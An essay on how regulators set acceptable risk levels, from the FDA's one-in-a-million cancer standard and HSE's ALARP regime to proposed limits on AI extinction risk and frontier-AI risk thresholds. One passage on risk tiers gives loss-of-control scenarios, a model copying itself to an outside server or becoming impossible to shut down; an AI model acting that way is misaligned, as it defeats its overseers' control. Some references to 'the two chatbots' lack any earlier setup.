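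Many people had complained that one in 100 million was too cautious, and the FDA agreed that it restricted useful products without doing much for public health. The agency wanted a level of risk that would not significantly increase cancer but was otherwise "as high as possible", so that farmers and food companies could keep using these substances. Outsiders had suggested figures from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The FDA found it difficult to choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and chose the stricter figure. Its reasoning was sensible, but would have supported one in 100,000 about as well.

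In 1977 the FDA applied the new figure to Mantel and Bryan's existing method, so it had decided to allow more risk. Some later accounts make the change look more technical. Sadowitz and Graham (1995), in *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks*, write that the FDA relaxed the figure when it switched to a more protective, linear dose-response model. The two changes would then have partly cancelled out, but the FDA was still using the older method when it adopted the new figure.

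The one-in-a-million figure is still in force. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), a company must supply a test that can detect a compound's residue at the concentration corresponding to a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. The figure sets only how sensitive the test must be, and meat with any detectable residue fails.

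### How a screening level became a target

A one-in-a-million standard made sense for something that everybody eats. If all 230 million Americans of the mid-1980s had eaten a residue carrying that risk throughout their lives, an upper estimate is that about 230 of them would have developed cancer because of it, or roughly three a year.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then adopted the figure for a different purpose. Sadowitz and Graham note that several of its offices applied it to a hypothetical person with the greatest possible exposure, such as someone who lives next to a waste site. If 500 people live that close, a risk of one in a million means 0.0005 extra cancers over their lifetimes, or one extra cancer for every 2,000 such sites. Each person's risk is the same as for the meat, but the standard protects far fewer people.

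In 1991 Kelly, a toxicology consultant, tried to find out why agencies used the one-in-a-million standard. She asked the White House, the EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace, two former heads of the EPA and many others. An official at one federal agency told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." Nobody she asked could name the source, though someone suggested it was the chance of being struck by lightning.

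Kelly concluded that the FDA had meant one in a million as a screening level, below which a risk was too small to deserve attention, but that other agencies had come to treat it as the largest risk anyone should accept. In her analogy, an official who can't tell whether a car has completely stopped might reasonably treat one mile an hour as stationary, but it would be absurd to make that the speed limit on a motorway.

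The documents support her only in part. In 1979 the FDA itself wrote of "the acceptable risk level", so the confusion began earlier than she suggests. She also says that the FDA received just two comments on its proposed rules, whereas the FDA referred to many. Her account of waste sites is better supported. The EPA's 1990 rules call one in a million a "point of departure" and generally accept risks up to one in 10,000, yet many officials treated the stricter figure as a requirement.

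In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had to show that a risk was significant before regulating it. As examples, Justice Stevens wrote that a reasonable person might well consider a risk of one in 1,000 significant, but not one in a billion. He left OSHA to judge the risks in between. OSHA later used one in 1,000 as its benchmark, and unions complained that this turned an example of a plainly serious risk into a level below which workers got no protection.

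### The same number in different units

Other industries have their own limits. The British figures in this table come from the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which sets out how the agency regulates workplaces and industrial sites.

| Standard | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, acceptable range at waste sites | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Extra cancers, per person per lifetime |
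| OSHA, benchmark for significant risk | 1 in 1,000 | Extra cancers, per worker per working lifetime |
| HSE, upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | Deaths, per person per year |
| HSE, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | Deaths, per person per year |
| HSE, "broadly acceptable" below this | 1 in a million | Deaths, per person per year |
| US nuclear regulator, core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Damaged cores, per reactor per year |
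| Aviation, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion | Each type of failure, per flight hour |

To compare the EPA's figures with HSE's, divide the lifetime risk by 70 years:

1/10,000 ÷ 70 = 1/700,000 per year

1/1,000,000 ÷ 70 = 1/70,000,000 per year

The most lenient end of the EPA's range is therefore close to the level at which HSE usually stops asking for improvements, and the EPA's one in a million is 70 times stricter than HSE's. HSE's limit for workers comes to about one in 23 over a 45-year career, but few British workers face a risk close to that. For example, the annual risk of death in construction was about one in 21,000 in 1999/2000.

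Even after the conversion, the figures aren't quite comparable. The EPA counts cancers, including those that patients survive, and deliberately overestimates the risk. Dividing by 70 also spreads the risk evenly across the years, although most cancers appear late in life.

The aviation figure looks by far the strictest, but it applies to only one type of failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the derivation. The overall aim is fewer than one accident per ten million flight hours from all the aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours:

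1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Someone who flies 20 hours a year would then have a two-in-a-million chance of being in such an accident, about the same order as HSE's broadly acceptable risk. A flight attendant who flies 800 hours a year would have a one-in-12,500 chance.

The nuclear figure measures the chance of damage to a reactor's core, not the chance of death. NRC staff proposed it in 1997 as a guide for decisions about individual plants. With 100 reactors that just meet it, a core would be damaged about once a century, and most of the radioactive material might stay inside the building, as it did at Three Mile Island. The commission also has a goal that living within ten miles of a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of dying of cancer. It calculated this added risk as about two in a million a year.

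A limit's effect also depends on how regulators apply it. When the NRC and EPA compared their approaches in the early 1990s, they found that the NRC's limit for public exposure to radiation allowed roughly ten times the lifetime risk at the top of the EPA's range. But the EPA tends to set strict limits and then grant exemptions, while the NRC has set lenient ones and required plants to reduce exposure further where they reasonably can, a requirement known as ALARA. Both agencies thought the practical results were largely the same. If the NRC drops ALARA, as it proposed in July 2026, its lenient limits will matter more.

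### Tolerable risks and ALARP

HSE divides risks into three regions. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the lowest region are "broadly acceptable", comparable to those that people ignore in daily life. Risks in between are tolerable. People put up with them in return for jobs, electricity or convenience, provided the risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE stresses that tolerating a risk does not mean being happy with it.

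The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The owner could refuse to act only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

A hypothetical factory has 1,000 workers, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident there each year. A new guard on a machine would halve that risk for 20 years, preventing one death on average. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million (an invented figure), a guard that cost £3 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the factory's owner would probably still have to install it, because £3 million isn't grossly out of proportion to £2 million. The owner could refuse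 a guard that cost £100 million.

The answer changes somewhere between £3 million and £100 million, but neither the courts nor HSE have said where. HSE has no formula, although it expects companies to accept a greater disproportion when the risk is greater. This leaves room for judgement but makes the duty hard to predict. HSE also ignores whether a particular company can afford the measure, because otherwise workers at struggling companies would get less protection.

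Most companies don't have to do this calculation, because they follow established good practice and HSE usually accepts that as enough. A new technology has little established practice to follow, so its developers would have to weigh the risks and costs explicitly. They couldn't simply copy each other, because HSE warns that something everyone in an industry does may still not be good practice.

### Accidents that kill 50 people

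Limits on individual risk treat ten separate deaths the same as one accident that kills ten people. HSE thinks society minds the single accident more, so it has another criterion for industrial sites. If an accident could kill 50 or more people, its estimated frequency should be no higher than one in 5,000 a year.

This figure came from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where several large industrial installations stood close to people's homes. After Parliament had discussed reports on the danger and the companies had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE based its criterion on that judgement. HSE is stricter about new housing, because refusing permission to build costs much less than moving a chemical plant. It generally advises against building homes where a resident's risk of death would exceed ten in a million a year.

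The 50-death criterion applies to only one of the two chatbots, though both give their users the same individual risk, one death per million people a year. That risk is at the edge of what HSE calls broadly acceptable. Chatbot A kills people one at a time, so the criterion doesn't apply to it. Chatbot B has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. That is five times the permitted frequency, for an accident 200 times as large as the 50-death minimum. HSE cautions that the criterion may not suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, so it can't simply be transferred to software.

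### Ways to justify a limit

The simplest argument for a limit is that other risks are much larger. HSE puts the average person's risk of death from all causes at about one in 100 a year, so adding one in a million increases it by only 0.01%. In 1977 the FDA similarly mentioned that car accidents killed about one American in 4,000 each year. That risk is 250 times one in a million, but it is annual, while the FDA's cancer risk was over a lifetime. Over 70 years the car risk comes to about one in 57, or 17,500 times the cancer risk.

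Such comparisons help people understand how large a risk is, but they don't justify imposing it. A factory owner whose fumes kill one neighbour a year can't excuse himself by pointing out that heart disease kills more.

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, suggested looking at what risks people already accept, an approach that economists call revealed preference. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the dangers of various activities with their benefits, separating voluntary risks from involuntary ones. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* explains that people can normally use their own values and experience to decide whether to take voluntary risks, such as driving or rock climbing. Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones with the same benefits.

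An advantage of this approach is that it relies on what people do instead of what they say. But people may take a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative. The National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* reports that some studies have found that dangerous jobs pay more, which suggests that workers want compensation for the danger. That reasoning fails for a worker who doesn't know that a chemical causes cancer, or who lives in a town with one employer.

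Cost-benefit analysis tests whether reducing a risk is worth the money. It can prevent waste, but on its own it allows any level of risk to a few people if enough others benefit. Suppose a plant brings a million people £100 each a year and gives each of its 100 neighbours a 10% annual chance of death. At £2 million a death, the expected harm is £20 million a year and the benefit is £100 million, so the plant passes even though each neighbour's risk is 1,000 times HSE's limit for the public.

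The remaining option is to ask people what risk they find acceptable. The Open University says society as a whole should decide, with no group in a privileged position. In 1990 the NRC tried to decide for the public by classifying some radiation as "below regulatory concern", including doses at closed nuclear sites that carried a lifetime cancer risk of about 3.5 in 10,000. The public objected, and the commission gave up the policy.

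Deliberation can also fail, because a majority can vote for a risk that falls on someone else. HSE therefore sets an upper limit to protect each individual, compares costs and benefits to decide most of what happens below that limit, and lets public consultation influence both. It also considers the best available technology, but does not rely on it alone, because doing so would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

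A fixed number also appeals to elected politicians. American environmental laws often tell an agency to provide an "ample margin of safety" and let the agency decide how much that is. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992), in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, describe how members of Congress began proposing numerical limits, or "bright lines", to give officials less discretion. The Clean Air Act of 1990 includes one, but exceeding it only triggers further regulation.

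### What agencies did in 132 decisions

American agencies rarely said in advance which cancer risks they would act on, but their decisions show a pattern. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions and compared the estimated risk before each decision with what the agency did.

Agencies acted on every chemical that gave the most exposed people a lifetime cancer risk above about four in 1,000. They never acted on risks below one in 10,000 when few people were exposed, or below about one in a million when the whole country was. Between these levels, the decision depended largely on cost. Agencies regulated when saving a life cost less than about $2 million and otherwise did not, although this finding rests on only 23 chemicals.

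For example, the EPA decided not to act on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, although they gave the most exposed people a lifetime risk of about one in 1,000. The EPA acknowledged that it might have acted on that risk alone, but it chose not to because it expected so few deaths in total, and partly because of the cost. People living next to such a plant may not find this decision reasonable, even though an official who looks only at total deaths will.

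Kelly cites the study as evidence that the government's real standard was about one in 10,000, which is true only for small populations. Sadowitz and Graham looked at the levels of risk in laws and regulations and found no coherent system, with figures from one in 100 to one in 100 million. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because agencies with different official standards can still make similar decisions.

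Travis and colleagues recommended turning the pattern into explicit guidelines, which would make decisions more predictable. But the pattern only shows what officials did, mostly under one president, Ronald Reagan. If they undervalued people living near phosphorus plants, officials who followed the guidelines would keep doing so.

### Can tiny risks be ignored?

Lawyers have a maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A de minimis risk is one too small to regulate. American courts have accepted this idea in general but have not always applied it. In 1979 a court ruled that the FDA could normally ignore such risks. But courts ruled in 1987 that the FDA could not ignore them for food colourings, and in 1992 that the EPA could not ignore them for certain pesticides in processed food, because Congress had prohibited carcinogens in both, however small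 the risk.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette criticizes the idea in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). One of her objections is that an average can hide serious danger to some people. If a million people face an average risk of one in a million, they may all face that same risk, or 1,000 of them may live beside a chemical plant and face a risk of one in 1,000 while the rest face none.

She also objects that small risks add up. Someone who faces 1,000 separate hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing them this year, has a total risk of about one in 1,000. That is ten times HSE's limit for the public, yet a regulator who looked at each hazard separately would dismiss all of them and find no company at fault. A company can also make its risk look negligible by measuring it over a smaller unit, such as per question instead of per user for the medicines chatbot.

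Defenders of de minimis limits reply that regulators have limited time. HSE says that making companies formally address every hazard in a workplace would be "an excessive and largely useless burden". For example, suppose that besides the 1,000 one-in-a-million hazards there are five that each carry a risk of one in 10,000, and that the regulator can eliminate only five hazards this year. Eliminating the five larger ones would reduce a person's annual risk by five in 10,000, which is 100 times the reduction from eliminating five of the small ones.

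HSE's second reply is that many small risks come with benefits that make people safer overall. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million a year in Britain, but it also runs hospitals and lights staircases. Adding up the deaths it causes without subtracting those it prevents would overstate its overall harm.

These replies justify dealing with large risks first, but they don't justify ignoring the total of the small ones. Aircraft engineers keep track of that total by dividing a limit for the whole aircraft among its possible failures. If an aircraft had 1,000 possible failures instead of 100, each would have to be ten times as rare to keep the same total. Nobody does the same for all the products and pollutants that most people encounter, so regulators can't be sure that a one-in-a-million risk is always trivial.

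### What the probability leaves out

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes surveys in which experts and members of the public ranked the same hazards. Two of the lay groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while the experts ranked it 20th. When researchers asked lay people to estimate deaths in a typical year, their answers were roughly in line with the official estimates, which were low for nuclear power. They called it risky for other reasons, including its potential for catastrophe and its threat to future generations.

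Slovic found that two groups of characteristics explained much of the difference. One was dread, which went with a lack of control, many deaths at once, and an unfair division of the risks and benefits. The other was unfamiliarity, which was greatest for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to take effect. He also argued that people treat an accident as a signal of what may follow. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little public worry beyond the crash itself, while a minor accident with a poorly understood technology can lead people to expect worse. This reaction makes sense, because people learn more from an accident when they have little previous experience with the technology.

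Sandman, who defined risk as hazard plus outrage, gives a similar list of factors that affect how angry people get about a risk, including whether they chose it, whether they can control it, whether it is fair, and whether they trust the people in charge. He compares going skiing with being pushed down a mountain on slippery sticks. The chance of a broken leg could be the same, but only the skier agreed to it.

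Consent is harder to obtain than this comparison suggests. Shrader-Frechette points out that the people who face the greatest risks are often the least able to refuse them. A well-paid, well-educated worker can turn down a dangerous job, so the people who take it tend to have few other offers. Gadian, in *The Principle of Acceptable Risk*, asks whether it can ever be entirely right to endanger a worker mainly to enrich other people, a question that a lower probability of harm makes less urgent but doesn't answer.

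### When public alarm misdirects protection

Taking public fears seriously can also lead to deaths. Kelly notes that the EPA's scientific advisers ranked hazardous waste near the bottom of their list of actual risks, while public pressure and Congress had put it near the top of the agency's priorities. Estimates for cleaning up every American site ran as high as $1 trillion.

If a site has 500 close neighbours, reducing their lifetime cancer risk from one in 10,000 to one in a million would prevent about 0.05 cancers. If the cleanup cost $5 million, that would be about $100 million per cancer prevented. At the $2 million per life that Travis and colleagues found, the same money could save two or three people elsewhere, who don't attend public meetings because they don't know they would benefit.

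Radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, is an example of the opposite mistake. The EPA recommended that homeowners act when their lifetime cancer risk from radon was about one in 100, which is 100 times the highest risk in its usual range for waste sites. Even then, homeowners didn't have to do anything. People are less angry about radon because no company put it there, but that doesn't reduce the cancer risk.

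Officials can respond better if they find out why people are alarmed. Residents who believe a site gives them a one-in-100 chance of cancer, when the true figure is one in 100,000, need accurate information from someone they trust. Other residents may know the figure but object that a company profits while they bear the risk. Repeating that the risk is small won't satisfy them, but compensation, a say in the decision or the right to inspect the site might.

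Sometimes people are also alarmed by a risk that the average does not show. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, which is below HSE's broadly acceptable level. But people were angry about landlords who avoided paying for simple safety checks on gas heating, because their tenants, often young people, faced a greater risk than everyone else. HSE took action against landlords and publicised the need for annual checks, even though the national average was low enough that it could have done nothing.

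## How much risk from AI would be acceptable?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit on the risk of human extinction. He argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion (quoted in Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*).

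### From meltdown to extinction

Russell's starting figure varies. In New Delhi he said that European reactors must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). In Munich he put the accepted risk of a meltdown at one in a million, according to Koch's *Germansplaining*. Official limits are looser than both figures. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, gives one in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage in the United States and one in 100,000 for reactor failure in France. Russell sets his limit for extinction ten to 100 times lower than his starting figure, so starting from the American figure would give a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

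His next step makes the limit more lenient, because extinction would be much more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill about 820,000 times as many, and the limit would have to be about one in eight trillion a year to keep expected deaths equal. In Munich, Russell also compared one in 100 million to the risk from an asteroid, which gives a sense of scale but doesn't justify the limit.

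The one supposed precedent for setting a numerical limit on the risk of destroying the world comes from the Second World War, when physicists working on the American atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Buck published this in 1959, and people often retell it as the reason the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, went ahead in 1945.

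The story is doubtful. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability, because the physics showed that ignition was impossible. The Los Alamos report on the question gives safety factors, not probabilities. If the story is true, a few officials would have accepted a three-in-a-million risk on everyone's behalf, which is 300 times Russell's looser limit. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that is roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

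### What the estimates come to per year

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* To compare this with an annual limit, assume that the chance p is the same every year and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving all ten:

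(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9

p = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

That is about 1% a year, or roughly a million times Russell's looser limit and ten million times his stricter one.

Many estimates don't come with a period. Whitworth lists 10% from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The annual risk depends heavily on how many years each total covers:

| Total risk | Per year, over 10 years | Per year, over 30 years | Per year, over 100 years |
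|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.35% | 0.11% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 0.95% | 0.29% |

Even the lowest figure in the table is about 100,000 times Russell's looser limit. Russell told Whitworth that AI was 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which fits a 10% risk spread over a century. He has also given much larger multiples, 10 million in Munich and 10 to 50 million in New Delhi. He appears to have reached these by dividing a total risk by an annual limit, which exaggerates the gap.

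The estimates don't all refer to the same harm. Whitworth presents Amodei's 25% as the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity, but in New Delhi Russell described it as the chance of killing every person on Earth. A disaster that killed a billion people would fit only Whitworth's description.

A constant annual risk is also only a convenient assumption. If nearly all the danger came in the year when a company first built a superhuman system, that year's risk would be close to 10%. A risk that stayed at 1% a year would add up to about 65% over a century, and someone who expects the danger to pass would reject that figure.

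Engineers sometimes compare risks of very different sizes by their log odds, log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). For rare events this is close to log₁₀(p), so a one-in-a-million risk has log odds of about −6. An even chance has log odds of 0.

| Risk or limit | Probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper, before its repair | 1 in 16 a year | −1.2 |
| Extinction, from Hubinger's estimate | 1% a year | −2.0 |
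| Core damage, American limit | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | −4.0 |
| Failure of an American bridge, design target | 1 in 320,000 a year | −5.5 |
| Extinction, Russell's limits | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | −8 to −9 |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | −9 |

The units differ, so a gap of one step on this scale means little, but a gap of six or seven steps is too large for the units to explain. The Citicorp Center is the only case in the table with a risk as high as Hubinger's estimate. When its engineer discovered the danger in 1978, the owners had welders reinforce the building at night.

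Someone who thinks Russell's limit is absurdly strict can still object to a risk of 1% a year. That is 100 times HSE's upper limit for the public and ten times its limit for workers, and it would roughly double the average person's chance of dying in a given year. This assumes that Hubinger's estimate is about right.

### Why one in a million is too high for extinction

Suppose a government allowed AI companies to impose a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year. Each person's risk would then be at the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. But about 8.2 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is

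8,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,200 a year

A pollutant that gave everyone on Earth the same individual risk would also kill about 8,200 people a year. The pollutant would kill some people every year, while the extinction risk would kill nobody in almost every year but could kill everyone at once. Chatbots A and B differ in the same way. A limit on individual risk treats the two hazards as equal, so it can't be the only limit on a catastrophe that everyone shares.

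HSE's criterion for large accidents permits an accident that kills 50 or more people up to once in 5,000 years. A one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction is 200 times lower, but the criterion doesn't settle whether that is acceptable. Anyone who extends it to extinction has to decide how quickly the permitted probability should fall as the number of deaths rises.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a Dutch nuclear rule that falls steeply. An accident that kills 10 × N people may have a probability of at most 1/100,000 divided by N², so an accident ten times as deadly has to be 100 times as rare. Extending each rule to 8.2 billion deaths gives these limits:

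| Rule | Highest permitted chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| One in a million for each individual | 1 in a million |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |
| HSE's 50-death criterion, reduced in proportion to deaths | 1 in 820 billion |
| Dutch nuclear rule | 1 in 7 × 10²² |

The risk from asteroids alone is many times higher than the last of these limits, so that limit is useless in practice. No regulator designed any of the industrial rules for extinction, and the rules can't establish what the limit should be. Regulators disagree even about accidents on a familiar scale. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

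The mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. By the same calculation, an extinction risk of 1% a year means 82 million expected deaths a year.

### Writing a threshold

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by capability or by estimated risk, and most chose capability. Koessler and colleagues explain what a company or regulator would have to decide in order to write a risk threshold. "AI must not create more than a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe" leaves most of it open. A complete version might read:

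> In any 12 months, there must be less than a one-in-100,000 chance that frontier models from all companies together cause a biological attack that kills at least 10,000 people anywhere in the world and would not have happened without the models.

The strictness of a risk threshold depends on the period and the population it covers. Terrorists may need several years to develop a biological weapon, so assessors who counted only attacks within 12 months of a model's release could miss most of the risk. An attacker can use an AI model against a target anywhere, so assessors can't count only the people who live within a fixed distance, as regulators can for a nuclear plant.

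The words "would not have happened without them" limit the threshold to the risk that AI adds. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating this added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also suggest that a threshold could exclude indirect effects, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI, because a general-purpose technology contributes a little to very many events.

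As with aircraft failures, the more categories a regulator divides a risk into, the stricter each limit has to be. American regulators once limited casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast in rocket launches to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same.

The number of companies matters for the same reason. If the one-in-100,000 limit applied to each company, and 20 companies with independent risks were each exactly at the limit, the total risk would be about one in 5,000. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers* that discussions of AI risk usually look at one company at a time, although society bears the risk from all of them. A regulator could set a total and give each company a share, but would have to reduce the existing shares whenever a new company entered the market.

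Deaths are the easiest harm to write into a threshold because people can count them. Koessler and colleagues accept starting with deaths, provided that regulators don't neglect discrimination, disinformation and social disruption. These harms need a unit of measurement before they can have a threshold. A rough threshold for them may be better than none, since models could change several times before anyone agrees on a perfect threshold.

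### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

In theory, a developer could estimate a model's risk before release and compare it with the threshold, but Koessler and colleagues think current estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and then basing most decisions on capability tests.

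The biological threshold above can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose 20 people a year would seriously try to use AI models for such an attack, and assessors have estimated how much each level of model ability would add to one person's chance of success.

| What the models can do | Added chance of success per person | Expected attacks a year without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
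|---|---|---|---|
| Explain textbook biology | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500,000 | None |
| Solve problems in the laboratory | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 99.5% |
| Guide a novice through every step | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 99.995% |

The capability threshold should be set between textbook biology and laboratory help, because that is where the risk first exceeds one in 100,000. The calculation also shows how good the safeguards must be. A developer might be able to stop 99.5% of attempts, but it would struggle to show that it could stop the 99.995% required for a model that can guide a novice through every step, so it should probably not release such a model.

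If there were 200 would-be attackers instead of 20, even the textbook model would exceed the limit. Tenfold errors are likely, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or bring in outside testers, before going ahead.

They see several advantages in setting risk thresholds even while the estimates are poor. A company that chooses its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. It can also compare its spending on preventing cyberattacks with its spending on preventing biological attacks, because both thresholds use the same units. Regulators can limit the level of risk instead of requiring specific safeguards that may soon be out of date.

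The main danger is that a company will produce a low estimate to pass. Koessler and colleagues suggest including assessors from outside the company and asking different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. A regulator may still have to make its own estimates, which requires expertise that few regulators have.

None of this works well for Russell's limit. By the rule of three, it would take 300 million years without an extinction to show from experience alone that the annual chance is below one in 100 million. Developers would instead have to prove from a system's design that it was safe. Russell accepts this and wants them to bear the burden of proof, as aircraft manufacturers do. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares slowing AI development to driving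 towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, and wants a barrier that developers can pass only by demonstrating safety. Since nobody can yet provide such a proof, his limit would amount to a ban on the systems it covered. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for a ban outright, arguing that lesser measures would reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level.

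### Risk tiers

Caputo and colleagues, who wrote up a meeting of experts at Oxford, propose sorting AI systems into several tiers, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", instead of using a single threshold to decide which may go ahead. A system's tier would depend on the probability and severity of harm, and each tier would have its own safeguards. Developers would classify a system before training it, again at later stages, and after release. They would not release a system unless they could bring it down to an acceptable tier.

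To illustrate the format, Caputo and colleagues suggest that an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the former and a 5% chance of the latter might not be. Whether a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable depends on what "serious" means. A 1% chance of a costly cyberattack may be tolerable, but a 1% chance of extinction is a million times Russell's looser limit. Caputo and colleagues therefore want each category of harm to correspond to a measured quantity, such as deaths or economic damage.

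They think cybersecurity is the best place to start, because companies already report attacks and minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones. For harms that are hard to measure, they suggest tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario as the highest tier and partial versions below it. For loss of control, a lower tier might be a model that copies itself to an outside server, and a higher one might be a model that nobody can shut down. Tiers are less precise than probabilities, but a developer could still recognise when it had moved up a tier.

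### Weighing extinction against growth

All these limits concern harm, but how much risk is acceptable also depends on what people get in return. A patient who will otherwise die may reasonably accept an operation with a one-in-ten chance of killing them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor, which is true of planes and reactors but not of every drug.

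Behrens and Özcan found that governments commonly weigh benefits against harm when they set limits in nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation. Few regulators do this systematically. Koessler and colleagues mention that shipping regulators took the ratio of economic benefit to deaths in aviation and applied it to ships, measuring benefit by company revenue. This method would suit AI poorly because revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

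In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) calculates how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify, to work out when society should continue developing AI rapidly and when it should stop. In a simple version that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, AI makes the economy grow by about 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

The answer depends on how much people benefit from getting richer. Let c be a person's consumption, with today's level as 1, and let u be their wellbeing, or utility, with death as 0. Assume that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. One common formula is log utility:

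u = 6 + ln c

Under log utility, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are. A year of 10% growth adds about 0.1 to u, but it also brings a 1% chance of losing all of u. People should continue until the expected loss equals the gain:

0.01 × u = 0.1, so u = 10

Since u starts at 6 and rises by 0.1 a year, this takes 40 years. If people survive, they are then about 55 times as rich as they were at the start. The chance that AI has killed everyone by then is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%.

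Other formulas assume that extra money loses its value faster. Economists measure this with a number, γ (gamma), which is 1 for log utility. With γ = 2 and the same starting point, the formula is

u = 7 − 1/c

Now u can never exceed 7, however rich people become, so they have much less to gain and just as much to lose. The same calculation gives these results:

| Utility function | Years of AI-driven growth before stopping | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
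|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

In later lecture slides, Jones (2025) treats the danger as a single gamble and calls the choice the "Oppenheimer Question". The cut-off is again 33% with log utility and falls to 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3.

With log utility, a person would be indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their income for life. With γ = 2, they would refuse any coin toss that could halve their income, however large the prize. Many people would refuse the first bet, which suggests that log utility overstates their willingness to gamble. Jones calls models with log utility "remarkably unconcerned" with existential risk.

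Even the cautious cut-offs are far higher than the limits in other industries. A risk of 2% is two million times Russell's looser limit, though the 2% is a total risk and Russell's limit is annual. The cut-offs are so high partly because the model treats extinction as the loss of the wellbeing of people who could otherwise have grown richer. A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objects that the model leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it.

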